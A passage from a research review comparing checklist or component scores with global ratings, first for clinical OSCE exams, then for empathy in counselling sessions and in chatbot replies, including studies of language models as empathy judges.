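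This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In a follow-up study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues coded every utterance in filmed interviews by the same numbers of clerks, residents and family physicians. All three groups averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, or over 90 in an interview. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the family physicians'. The rest included empathic comments, information and summaries of what the patient had said, none of which earns marks on a checklist that only counts questions.

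The fall from 76% to 67% is in the expected direction but small. When Hodges and colleagues looked at how each type of utterance was spread over the interview, only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups. They concluded that the patterns were "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification". The coding recorded the type of each utterance, which gives little evidence of whether the experts chose better questions.

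### Gains with training at 27 stations

Wood and Pugh think the 1999 result became doctrine although it came from only two psychiatry stations. They tested it on three years of an annual OSCE for internal medicine residents in Ottawa. Each year's exam had nine new stations and 73 to 86 candidates in their first to fourth years of training. If the doctrine were right, ratings should have risen with training while checklist scores stayed flat. They found that pattern at one station out of 27. At 13 stations both scores rose equally, and at most of the others neither did.

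Their suggested reasons for the difference include the design of the checklists and the difficulty of the stations. Older checklists tended to include everything a candidate could ask or do, while the Ottawa lists concentrated on the key features of each case, which leaves an expert fewer needless steps to skip. The Ottawa stations were also hard enough for fourth-year residents, whereas the 1999 stations were at the level of clerks. Even the most senior people in Ottawa were still in training, which may also matter. Checklist scores might rise throughout residency and fall only after years of practice, in which case both studies could be right.

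The same examiner filled in both forms in Ottawa, so one score may have influenced the other. Wood and Pugh call this a major limitation. Scores rose with training at 10 of the 12 stations where candidates talked an examiner through a diagnosis and a plan, but neither method showed a rise at any of the three communication stations. The results are therefore little evidence for or against using checklists to assess tone or empathy.

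### Forty-five studies that used both methods

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees in total, in which raters scored the same skill with both a checklist and a global rating scale. In the 16 studies that allowed the calculation, the pooled correlation between the two scores was 0.76, though the correlation varied widely from study to study.

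| Pooled reliability | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Across stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Across items on the form | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Raters agreed about equally well with either method. Global ratings had higher reliability across stations, which is the extent to which candidates who do well at one station also do well at the others. Ilgen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because each station needed its own checklist, while nearly all the studies with several stations used one global scale throughout. The high reliability across items on global scales could mean that the items belong together, but a halo effect would also produce it. Among the studies in the review that compared levels of training, Wood and Pugh counted 25 that found no difference between the methods, seven that favoured ratings and two that favoured checklists.

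These studies used simulators such as mannequins, virtual reality and animal models. About half concerned surgery, and only three non-technical skills. Ilgen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to non-technical skills, and suggest that technical skills may be easier to measure consistently than communication.

The word "global" is also misleading. The review applied it to any form with more than two response options per item, and the average global scale had six items, compared with 19 on the average checklist. The global score in the 1999 study came from five separate scales, and the Ottawa ratings were averages too. An essay examiner would call most of these ratings analytic. The research therefore mainly compares long lists of yes-or-no items with short lists of graded ones. A good result for "global" ratings is only weak evidence that adding up scores for separate parts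 loses something.

A yes-or-no item doesn't record how well someone performed a step. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* that a student who works quickly and one who fumbles each step before getting it right can earn the same ticks. They had 12 raters score films of 12 students doing four tasks, including haltering a cow. Among experienced raters, reliability was 0.76 for the checklist and 0.86 for the rating scale. Among novices, it was 0.42 and 0.70, so the checklist did not make up for lack of training. However, every rater completed the checklist first, which may have made the later ratings more consistent.

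### What a correlation of 0.76 allows

Squaring 0.76 gives 0.58, so either score accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other. Suppose the two scores have a joint normal distribution. The chance that they put two randomly chosen candidates in the same order is then

1/2 + arcsin(0.76)/π = 0.77

and they disagree about nearly one pair in four. Now take a candidate who is one standard deviation above average on the checklist, ahead of 84% of the others. The best guess for the global score is 0.76 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of

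√(1 − 0.76²) = 0.65

That puts 95% of such candidates between 0.51 standard deviations below average and 2.03 above it, or roughly the 30th to the 98th percentile. Two methods can rank a whole year of students similarly overall and still give some of them very different ranks.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. If different people had completed the two forms, reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.81 would have limited the correlation to about √(0.78 × 0.81) = 0.79, even if both forms measured the same thing. The pooled correlation of 0.76 is close to that limit. But in 39 of the 45 studies the same rater completed both forms, and a shared impression raises the correlation, so the pooled figure alone can't establish how far the two methods measure the same skill.

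Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, report results for 230 students at one station of a clinical examination at a British medical school. The correlation between checklist scores and global grades was about 0.77.

| Examiner's global grade | Passed on checklist | Failed on checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Very good or excellent | 61 | 0 |
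| Clear pass | 105 | 9 |
| Borderline | 26 | 22 |
| Clear fail | 0 | 7 |

Nine students failed on the checklist despite a clear pass from the examiner, and 26 passed on the checklist without a clear pass from the examiner. Together they are 15% of the group. All the disagreement is near the pass mark, since nobody with a clear fail passed on the checklist and nobody with one of the top two grades failed. Pell and colleagues suggest that examiners may notice unsafe or unprofessional behaviour for which the checklist has no item. That cannot explain all the disagreement, because at another station 25 students had a good global grade and failed on the checklist, while only eight had the reverse. An examiner there may have been rewarding something the checklist left out.

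Agreement also varies greatly from station to station. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) compared the two methods for 93 students at 20 stations in Saudi Arabia. The two scores shared from 35% of their variation at a physical examination station to 87% at a station on managing a patient's treatment (correlations of 0.59 and 0.93). The average was about 60%, close to the review's figure. The five history-taking stations ranged from 40% to 85%, so the type of skill predicted poorly how well the methods would agree.

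*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found a correlation of only 0.19 between checklist and global scores for 144 trainees, but the checklist had poor reliability. A nine-item competency scale correlated with the global score at 0.85. The trainees also took a knowledge test, which allows a rare comparison with something other than a rater's opinion. Test scores correlated with the global score at 0.27 and with the checklist at 0.14, which was not statistically significant. This is modest support for the global score, because handling an emergency takes more than knowing the facts.

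### Stations that test communication

Results for communication alone are few and contradictory. *A Closer Look at Checklist Scoring and Global Rating for Four OSCE Stations* (Sim, 2015) compares the two methods for 185 final-year students in Malaysia. The correlation was highest at the communication station, at 0.88, and lowest at the procedural station, at 0.62. The global scale had three points, and candidates with 6 to 10 marks out of 10 could receive the same "Pass", which may explain the lower figure. At every station the examiner completed the checklist before giving the global rating, so the 0.88 may partly reflect the examiner's memory of the checklist.

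In *Comparison of Patient-Physician Interaction Scores of Clinical Practice Examination*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) had an experienced standardized patient in Korea see 116 students about indigestion and rate each one's communication immediately afterwards on two rating scales. She later watched films of the consultations and answered 43 yes-or-no items taken from those scales. The checklist scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.29 for one scale and 0.30 for the other. The item "Did not use medical jargon" had almost no correlation with her ratings of how well students shared information.

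If a single impression had influenced all her marks, the correlation should have been higher. The comparison suggests that agreement between the two forms in other studies is partly due to raters filling in both on one occasion. But meeting a student in person is different from watching a film, so Kim and colleagues can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the film. All the scores also came from one woman playing one case.

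Empathy gives a more direct test, because researchers can count empathic remarks. For *Measuring empathy in OSCEs* (2026), Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues filmed 56 students in Geneva at an 18-minute station where the patient mentioned several worries in passing. Coders counted how often a student acknowledged a worry or responded to it with empathy. Students did this 1.7 times on average. The count correlated at 0.27 with the standardized patients' overall ratings of empathy and at 0.56 with those of a communication teacher who watched the films. Scores for non-verbal behaviour, such as posture and tone of voice, correlated more strongly with the same ratings, at 0.39 and 0.66.

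The teacher also helped with the coding, so her impressions may have raised both of her figures. The patients' ratings don't have that problem, and the count accounts for only about 7% of the variation in them. With so few remarks to count and only 56 students, the true figure could be much higher or lower. The results suggest that a list confined to what students say leaves out much of what patients respond to. They don't count against components in general, because Hepner and colleagues also scored non-verbal behaviour in parts, on five-point scales.

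*Improving the assessment of communication competencies in a national licensing OSCE* reports a proposal from a symposium of experts to score the result of the conversation instead of the technique. For example, an examiner would ask whether the candidate eased the patient's fear. As with "sounds warm", a rater can only answer that by judging the encounter as a whole. But it is harder for a student to rehearse a way of calming whichever patient they meet than to memorize "That must be very worrying" and get the mark for an empathic remark. This matters because, in earlier research cited by Sim, students changed their behaviour according to how they thought examiners were scoring them.

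## Counselling sessions: counting behaviours and rating empathy

The medical students in Geneva made fewer than two empathic remarks each, which left little to count. Counsellors make many more, and researchers often know what later happened to the clients, such as whether they drank less or lost weight. Researchers can therefore test whether counts or overall ratings better predict these outcomes, rather than just a rater's opinion.

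Much of this research concerns motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps people who are unsure whether to change a habit find their own reasons for changing it. These counsellors rely heavily on reflections, which are statements of what they understand the client to have said or meant.

The standard scoring instrument is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity scale (MITI). *Motivational interviewing competencies among UK family nurse partnership nurses* (Channon, Bekkers and colleagues, 2016) describes version 3.1.1. A coder listens to 20 minutes of a session and gives five global ratings from 1 to 5, including one for empathy. The top empathy score goes to a counsellor who understands even "what the client means but has not yet said".

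The coder also counts seven kinds of behaviour, without judging how well the counsellor performs them: open questions, closed questions, simple reflections, complex reflections, giving information, acts that fit the method (such as affirming the client), and acts that go against it (such as giving advice without permission). If a client is angry about what someone did, "you're furious about this" is a simple reflection, while "this behaviour is unacceptable to you" is a complex one because it adds meaning.

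Coders then turn the counts into ratios. The MITI's suggested thresholds for competence include two reflections for every question, 70% of questions open and 50% of reflections complex. Channon and colleagues note that these thresholds come from expert opinion rather than evidence about what helps clients.

### A reflection that misses the point

In this invented exchange, a man is seeing a counsellor about his drinking. She asks what happened this week, and he says his daughter has told him not to drive the grandchildren to school any more. "She doesn't want you driving them," the counsellor says. He says he has driven them for eight years. "You're angry with her for not trusting you," she says. He looks at the floor for a while, then says no, his daughter is right, and that is what upsets him.

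A coder would count one open question, one simple reflection and one complex reflection. That is two reflections per question, 100% open questions and 50% complex reflections, so the counsellor reaches the threshold for competence on all three ratios. But she has mistaken the man's shame for anger. If she had said "It hurts more because you think she has a point", the counts would have been the same. A new item such as "The reflection was accurate" would distinguish the two versions, but the coder would have to understand what the man was feeling to mark it.

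Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, describe a real case of this kind, in which a count would record two therapist responses as reflections even though the client reacted to them very differently. In the first, the therapist guessed, wrongly, at the self-criticism behind the feelings of failure of a client called Paula in the paper. Paula stayed silent, sighed deeply, waited almost nine seconds and said "no". In a later session, the therapist summed up how she was learning to stand up for herself without being too aggressive, and Paula readily agreed.

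### How far raters agree

Counts are supposed to make up for this weakness by being more reliable. In *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention assessed from recordings* (Noble, Godfrey and colleagues, 2018), two raters scored 22 consultations in which health advisers in London helped people lose weight. The table shows intraclass correlations for the mean of the two raters' scores. The last row is for a separate instrument, a seven-point scale of the bond between adviser and client, which the same raters used on the same recordings.

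| Score | Intraclass correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, global rating | 0.53 | −0.14 to 0.80 |
| Keeping to the topic, global rating | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
| Simple reflections | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
| Complex reflections | 0.63 | 0.11 to 0.85 |
| Open questions | 0.53 | −0.13 to 0.81 |
| Acts against the method | 0.37 | −0.52 to 0.74 |
| Empathy, other instrument | 0.79 | 0.50 to 0.91 |

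The figure for simple reflections was much higher than the one for empathy, but the figure for open questions was no higher, and the one for acts against the method was lower. The intervals are so wide that most of these differences could be due to chance. Complex reflections were also rare. One rater counted an average of 0.9 per consultation and the other 0.4.

The 0.79 in the last row suggests that empathy itself was not the main difficulty. On the MITI, the advisers' empathy scores were close together, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 on a five-point scale. Their scores varied more on the other instrument, which tends to raise an intraclass correlation.

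Researchers in another trial dropped all five global ratings because agreement on them was low, and measured quality by counts alone. Chinman, Ebener and colleagues (2018), in *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, studied CHOICE, a programme that uses motivational interviewing to discourage young people in California from drinking and taking drugs. Eight observers scored 16 filmed sessions, and the researchers compared their scores with those of an expert trainer. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 for the scores based on counts.

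Coders can agree closely on global ratings. Channon and colleagues trained five coders at a two-day workshop and had them practise together until every score had an intraclass correlation above 0.75. When two coders later scored the same 19 recordings, the correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across both global ratings and behaviour counts.

But the two methods gave very different results for the same recorded visits, in which English nurses saw first-time mothers under 20. In 81% of visits during pregnancy, the nurse's average global rating reached the MITI's threshold for beginners. Only 26% of these visits reached the beginner threshold for complex reflections, 15% for the ratio of reflections to questions, and 11% for open questions. The nurses had to ask many factual questions as part of a structured health programme, which lowered the last two ratios however considerately they asked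 them.

### Predicting empathy ratings from words

Coding 20 minutes of recording by hand takes around 90 minutes. In *Rate My Therapist* (2015), published before large language models were available, Xiao, Imel and colleagues tried to predict MITI empathy ratings from what counsellors said. They used 200 sessions from a study of training for drug and alcohol counsellors. The human ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.60.

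Their program learned which words and short phrases were more common in highly rated sessions, and they tested it on counsellors who were not in its training data. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 when it used human transcripts, and at 0.65 when it used automatic transcripts, even though these got about 45% of the words wrong. If the reliability of the ratings is 0.60, even a perfect measure of the empathy they reflect could correlate with them at only about √0.60 = 0.77.

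The task was easier because every session had either a high or a low empathy rating, with none in between. The fully automatic system put 82% of sessions in the right group, while guessing "high" every time would have been right for 60.5%. Individual human coders matched the average human judgement about 90% of the time.

Phrases typical of the highly rated sessions included "it sounds like" and "so you feel", which often introduce reflections. "You need to" and "have you ever" were typical of the others. So words can predict an overall impression of empathy quite well. But the counsellor in the invented exchange could easily have begun her mistaken guess with "it sounds like", and the program would probably have counted that in her favour. Xiao and colleagues tested the program only against other people's ratings, not against whether clients drank less or stopped taking drugs.

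### What happens to clients

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 82 groups of clients, 6,138 people in all. It found a correlation of 0.28 between ratings of a therapist's empathy and how well therapy turned out. The ratings therefore account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes, although results differed considerably between studies. Clients' ratings predicted outcomes best, according to a summary on the website Mad in America.

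An earlier edition of the review, *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), gives separate figures for each kind of rater. The table shows them beside the corresponding figure for reflections from the 2023 meta-analysis.

| Measure | Average correlation with outcome | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating of empathy | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating of empathy | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's rating of their own empathy | 0.20 | 11 |
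| Therapist's accuracy about the client | 0.08 | 5 |
| Use of reflections | 0.03 | 22 |

The differences between clients, observers and therapists could be due to chance. Accuracy predicted outcomes significantly less well than clients' ratings did, but these studies measured a different kind of accuracy from the kind missing in the invented exchange. Typically, therapists filled in a questionnaire about personality or symptoms as they thought the client would, and researchers compared their answers with the client's. A therapist might do well on that test and still mistake shame for anger during a conversation. Researchers can test moment-by-moment accuracy by playing back a recording and asking clients what they were feeling, but by 2011 no one had used this method to predict outcomes.

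The result for reflections is the strongest evidence in counselling against relying on counts. The 2023 meta-analysis covered 43 samples and 2,710 clients, and the average correlation was close to zero whether researchers looked at the client's next remark, the whole session or the end of treatment. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. Correlations were slightly higher for reflections of a client's wish to change (0.12) and reflections that summed up several things the client had said (0.15), but neither was statistically significant.

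The true average may be a little further from zero, because Elliott and colleagues entered a result as exactly zero when a study reported only that it was not significant. Therapists may also reflect more with clients who are struggling. If so, reflections could help each client and still show no correlation with outcome across clients. An experiment that varied the number of reflections at random could rule this out.

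### Whether the ratings are contaminated

The correlations for rated empathy have the opposite weakness, because something other than empathy may have raised them. A client who is getting better may feel grateful and rate the therapist as more understanding. *Therapeutic empathy and recovery from depression in cognitive-behavioral therapy* (1992) tried to separate the two directions of influence in 185 patients. In its statistical model, empathy had a moderate to large effect on recovery, while depression had quite a small effect on rated empathy. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but the correlation of 0.25 for observers also supports it, since observers were not being treated and had no such reason to feel grateful.

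A halo effect is harder to rule out. In an early review cited in the 2011 edition, ratings of empathy correlated at 0.62 with ratings of the therapist's genuineness and at 0.53 with ratings of positive regard for the client. Clients may largely be rating how much they like the therapist. This matters less for predicting recovery, because liking a therapist may itself help a client recover, but it makes the ratings weaker evidence about empathy in particular.

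Doctors' and patients' ratings of empathy can also be almost unrelated. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* reports a correlation of only 0.12 between doctors' ratings of their own empathy and patients' ratings of it. The patients' ratings were associated with their anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being, while the doctors' ratings were not associated with patients' anxiety or satisfaction. Some of this difference is expected, because patients rated both the doctor's empathy and their own satisfaction.

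### Counts and ratings on the same sessions

The meta-analyses of empathy and of reflections drew on different studies, so differences between their clients or methods may explain some of the gap between 0.28 and 0.03. The weight-loss consultations allow a small but direct comparison. Half of the 22 participants later lost at least 5% of their weight. Raters who did not know which participants had done so gave this group's consultations an average of 3.4 for MITI spirit, which combines three of the global ratings, and gave the other group's 3.1. Complex reflections made up 8.2% of reflections in the successful group and 10.4% in the other.

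Neither difference was statistically significant. With 11 people in each group, a study will usually detect only differences larger than about 1.2 standard deviations. The difference in spirit was about half a standard deviation, roughly what a correlation of 0.28 would produce, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. The groups differed more in consultation length (21.7 minutes against 16.1) than in any MITI score, but that difference was not significant either.

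In the CHOICE trial, researchers kept only the counts. In the second year, clubs that received extra support in running the programme scored better on two of the four count-based measures. At these clubs, 95% of the relevant statements by staff fitted the method, compared with 81% at the other clubs. The young people's attitudes and intentions about cigarettes, alcohol and marijuana did not differ between the groups. However, most had given low-risk answers from the start, which left little room for improvement, so the trial is weak evidence that the counted behaviours don't matter. Researchers could still use the counts to tell whether the extra support changed what staff said.

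### Reliability and validity

Close agreement between raters doesn't make a score valid, meaning that it measures what people want to use it for. A simple formula connects reliability and validity when errors are random:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

Combining the reliabilities from the weight-loss study with the correlations from the meta-analyses illustrates how much observer disagreement matters. If researchers measured outcomes without error, perfectly reliable observers would raise the correlation for rated empathy from 0.25 to about 0.34 (0.25/√0.53). The correlation for simple reflections would stay at about 0.03 (0.03/√0.83). Poor agreement therefore can't explain why counts of reflections predict so little, but the true correlation for empathy ratings may be higher than the published one.

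The formula also supports the decision to drop the global ratings in the CHOICE trial, because a score with no reliability cannot predict anything. But researchers can often improve reliability by training raters, as Channon and colleagues did, or by using more of them. The reliability of 0.53 for empathy is for the mean of two raters. By the usual formula for averaging, it would be about 0.36 with one rater and 0.69 with four. Adding coders would not make a count of reflections measure whether the reflections were right.

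Some counts may still be valid. Channon and colleagues cite a review of how motivational interviewing works, whose most consistent finding was that clients did worse when counsellors acted against the method, for example by confronting them. Sibley similarly argued that some features can rule a quality out, even though none can guarantee it. But in the weight-loss study, the count of acts against the method was one of the least reliable. One rater found an average of 8.2 per consultation and the other 4.8, presumably because deciding whether a counsellor has confronted someone or just disagreed takes judgement.

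### Rating the parts of empathy

Raters can also score parts of empathy by quality instead of counting them. *Formality in psychotherapy* describes the Therapist Empathy Scale, which sums nine items, each scored from 1 to 7. One item covers how much energy the therapist's voice has and how much it adapts to the client's mood. In a study of 39 counselling sessions in Cantonese, the scale's internal consistency was 0.96, which implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between the nine items. As with the global scales in medicine, the parts of empathy may really be that closely correlated, or a halo effect may have raised the figure.

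So the evidence favours judging how well a counsellor did something over counting how often they did it. It doesn't favour single overall scores over sums in general, since some of the ratings that researchers call empathy are themselves sums.

Elliott and colleagues say that training courses have often taught simplistic ideas about reflections and encouraged counsellors to use them indiscriminately. They recommend watching how the client responds, and treating a sigh or lukewarm agreement as a sign that the reflection missed. A coder could check whether the client confirmed a reflection and, if not, whether the counsellor corrected it. None of the studies in their meta-analysis judged reflections this way, so it is unknown whether such items would predict outcomes better. They would be harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, because they depend partly on the client's response.

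## Empathy in chatbot replies: component scores and what people feel

Researchers who study online support distinguish expressed empathy, which outside raters judge from the text, from felt (or perceived) empathy, which only the recipient can report. They do this because someone scoring a single written reply usually has only the original message and the reply. When a counsellor misreads a client in a session, the client can sigh or say no, and a coder can take that into account.

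EPITOME is a widely used framework for scoring the components of expressed empathy. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for websites where people post about their mental health and other users reply. Raters score each reply 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three components. The examples below are possible replies to someone who writes "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

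| Component | What the reply does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings or experiences the person has not mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

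A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 on all three components. Eight trained crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks) scored about 10,000 replies, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.69. Sharma and colleagues did not collect ratings from the people who had asked for support, because of ethical risks, and they note that the empathy those people felt may differ from what raters see in the text.

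Biscuit's owner received two replies. Reply A earns 2 for emotional reactions because it expresses sympathy openly, and 1 for explorations because its question, "How are you feeling at this time?", is generic. It earns 0 for interpretations because it shows no understanding of what the dog meant to its owner, so its total is 3. Reply B also earns 2 for emotional reactions, for "I'm so sorry", and 0 for explorations because it asks nothing. Its score for interpretations depends on how a rater reads "Fourteen years of Biscuit at the door, and now she's gone." One rater might give the sentence 2 because it describes what the owner has lost, another 1 because it names no feeling, and a third 0 because it only repeats the facts. B's total is then 4, 3 or 2. EPITOME improves on the original four-item checklist, which put A ahead whatever the weights, but B scores higher than A only if the rater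 gives it 2 for interpretations.

### Which components experts agree on

Experts disagree about interpretations more than about either of the other two components. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 200 conversations in which one side described a problem and a person replied supportively. The study took 50 from each of four datasets and scored each set with its own framework. Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, EPITOME three, Perceived Empathy nine and Lend an Ear six.

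The experts were three communication specialists who co-wrote the paper. The researchers compared their ratings with those of crowdworkers and language models, and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The table shows results for eight of the 21 components. The first column of figures gives the median agreement across the three pairs of experts. The other two give the agreement of the experts' median rating with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and with the crowd.

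| Component | Framework | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Making the person feel understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
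| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most when scoring things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. To score an interpretation or a counsellor's reflection, they had to judge what the person was feeling, which left more room to disagree.

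The 0.29 agreement on understanding may make it look harder to judge than it is. Two of the three experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29, so the third probably read the question differently. Kumar and colleagues blame EPITOME's unclear definitions, and a clearer one might have helped. They also gave the experts only a brief overview, whereas communication researchers normally train together until they agree.

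Visibility doesn't explain all the differences either. Experts agreed fairly well on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, although they had to guess a stranger's reaction. The question's seven-point scale may have raised the measured agreement, because this kind of kappa tends to be higher on longer scales, and EPITOME's has only three points.

Across all 21 components, the model's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other (0.58). The comparison slightly favours the model, because the median of three experts' ratings is steadier than one expert's. Gemini was poor at recognizing when a reply dismissed someone's emotions, which is a serious weakness in a judge of emotional support.

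### Several scores from one impression

In two of the frameworks, the experts' scores for different components overlapped so much that they may have been scoring one impression several times. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one component's scores that the other components can predict. A VIF of 10 means that this share is 90%. The VIF was above 10 for all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy.

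Some of the overlap in Perceived Empathy is unsurprising, since "validated" and "affirmed" mean nearly the same thing. But Empathetic Dialogues rates replies on understanding of the person's feelings, relevance, and fluency. A reply can easily be fluent without showing understanding, so a halo effect seems likely there, although careful writers may also tend to do well on all three.

Specific components may still be worth labelling. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on one of 18 tasks related to empathy, then on another, and checked whether training on the first helped with the second. Tasks with labels for specific parts of empathy helped more often, and did harm less often, than tasks with broader labels. The precision of a task's definition of empathy predicted the benefit better than the amount of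 training data did.

Lahnala and colleagues put EPITOME in the broader group because its three levels combine many ways of expressing each component. Their results favour finer categories than EPITOME's, but only for predicting other researchers' labels. Most of those labels came from outside raters, so the experiments provide little evidence about what recipients feel.

### Guessing what the recipient felt

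Kumar and colleagues compared the raters' answers to six of the Perceived Empathy questions with those of the recipients, the people who had described their problems and received the replies. The median kappa between crowd and recipients was 0.33, and between experts and recipients it was only 0.11. The experts had agreed with each other at a kappa above 0.5 on most of these questions, so their guesses about how recipients would feel were fairly consistent, but they agreed poorly with what recipients reported.

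Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the other three took it as validation, encouragement to say more, or a sign of understanding.

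Recipients were generous too, mostly choosing 5, 6 or 7 out of 7. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups wanted to be nice, which would make their ratings look alike even if they admired different replies. The weighted kappa they used is sensitive to this. Suppose two people rank replies identically, each with a standard deviation of 1, but one scores every reply two points lower. Their kappa would be

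2 / (1 + 1 + 2²) = 0.33

The experts' 0.11 may therefore partly reflect strictness. A rank correlation would help show whether crowdworkers were really better at telling which replies made people feel understood. Even if they were, their 0.33 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

### Users who rated their own chatbots

In a small study of exercise coaching, component scores and users' ratings sometimes gave opposite results. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a WhatsApp chatbot. One was instructed not to be empathetic, a standard version kept the language model's usual manner, and the third looked for openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, and responded in ways modelled on health professionals. The analysis covers 13 participants, who switched versions every week for up to six weeks.

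Gemini 2.5 Pro used EPITOME to score 237 of the study's conversations. The chatbot version without empathy scored significantly lower on all three components, yet some participants rated it the most empathetic. Participants' average ratings still rose in the expected order, from 4.62 for the version without empathy to 4.79 for the standard version and 4.96 for the most empathetic version. These differences in average ratings were not statistically significant, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference.

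Li and colleagues conclude that ratings from ordinary users may not be a reliable way to assess a chatbot's empathy. That is reasonable if the aim is to check whether a chatbot followed its instructions, but users' ratings are better evidence of whether they feel that it cares. If that feeling is the aim, the component scores need checking.

The components did correlate weakly with other answers participants gave. Emotional reactions correlated at 0.25 with how useful people found the advice, and interpretations at 0.14, accounting for about 6% and 2% of the variation. Participants' intention to follow the advice improved faster with the most empathetic version than with the one without empathy, but their average intention over the whole study was slightly lower with the most empathetic version. Step counts did not differ significantly.

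*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, collected ratings from the people who had the conversations. In 695 conversations, 109 employees of a technology company talked to chatbots built on 2023 language models about topics they chose themselves, from writing tasks to personal crises. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on seven dimensions, including whether it understood their emotions, understood their point of view, responded appropriately and remembered what they had said.

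The seven ratings had an internal consistency of 0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.69 between them. Recipients, like experts, may therefore form one impression and report it several times. But in 8.4% of the chatbot replies for which recipients considered all seven dimensions relevant, they rated at least one dimension poor and another good.

Users often tied empathy to whether a response suited their situation. They ranked understanding their point of view as the most important dimension, followed by responding appropriately. One user said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Another, worried about several projects at once, received seven suggestions and said the list was overwhelming. The chatbot apologized and offered three more, and the user called its empathy superficial.

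A single poor reply was also associated with an overall rating about 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after Suh and colleagues adjusted for the chatbot, the user and the task. Averaging component scores across a conversation could easily hide it. But the same users labelled the individual replies shortly before giving their overall ratings, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

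### How much of felt empathy the scores explain

A direct test would regress felt empathy on component scores and report how much of the variation they explain. Suh and colleagues instead predicted overall ratings from the chatbot, the user's characteristics, the task and whether any reply was poor. These predictors explained 29% of the variation. Adding a separate baseline for each user raised this to 50%, so about a fifth of the variation came from lasting differences between users that their age, attitudes and other measured traits did not explain.

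Suh and colleagues also had GPT-4o read each conversation, along with definitions of the seven dimensions, and give one overall score. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' ratings, so they accounted for about 14% of the variation in rank. About 90% of conversations had an average user rating of good or very good, which left little variation to predict and probably lowered the correlation. Separate scores for each dimension might predict the ratings better or worse.

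### Three explanations for the gap

The difference between component scores and felt empathy could come from missing components, differences between users, or contexts that change what a component is worth. A simple equation shows how these explanations differ:

felt empathy = a + w₁ × reactions + w₂ × interpretations + w₃ × explorations + m

The term a is how generously a user tends to rate, the weights w are how much each component matters, and m is the effect of everything the list leaves out. If components are missing, m varies from reply to reply. If users differ, a and the weights vary from person to person. If context matters, the weights vary between situations, even for the same person.

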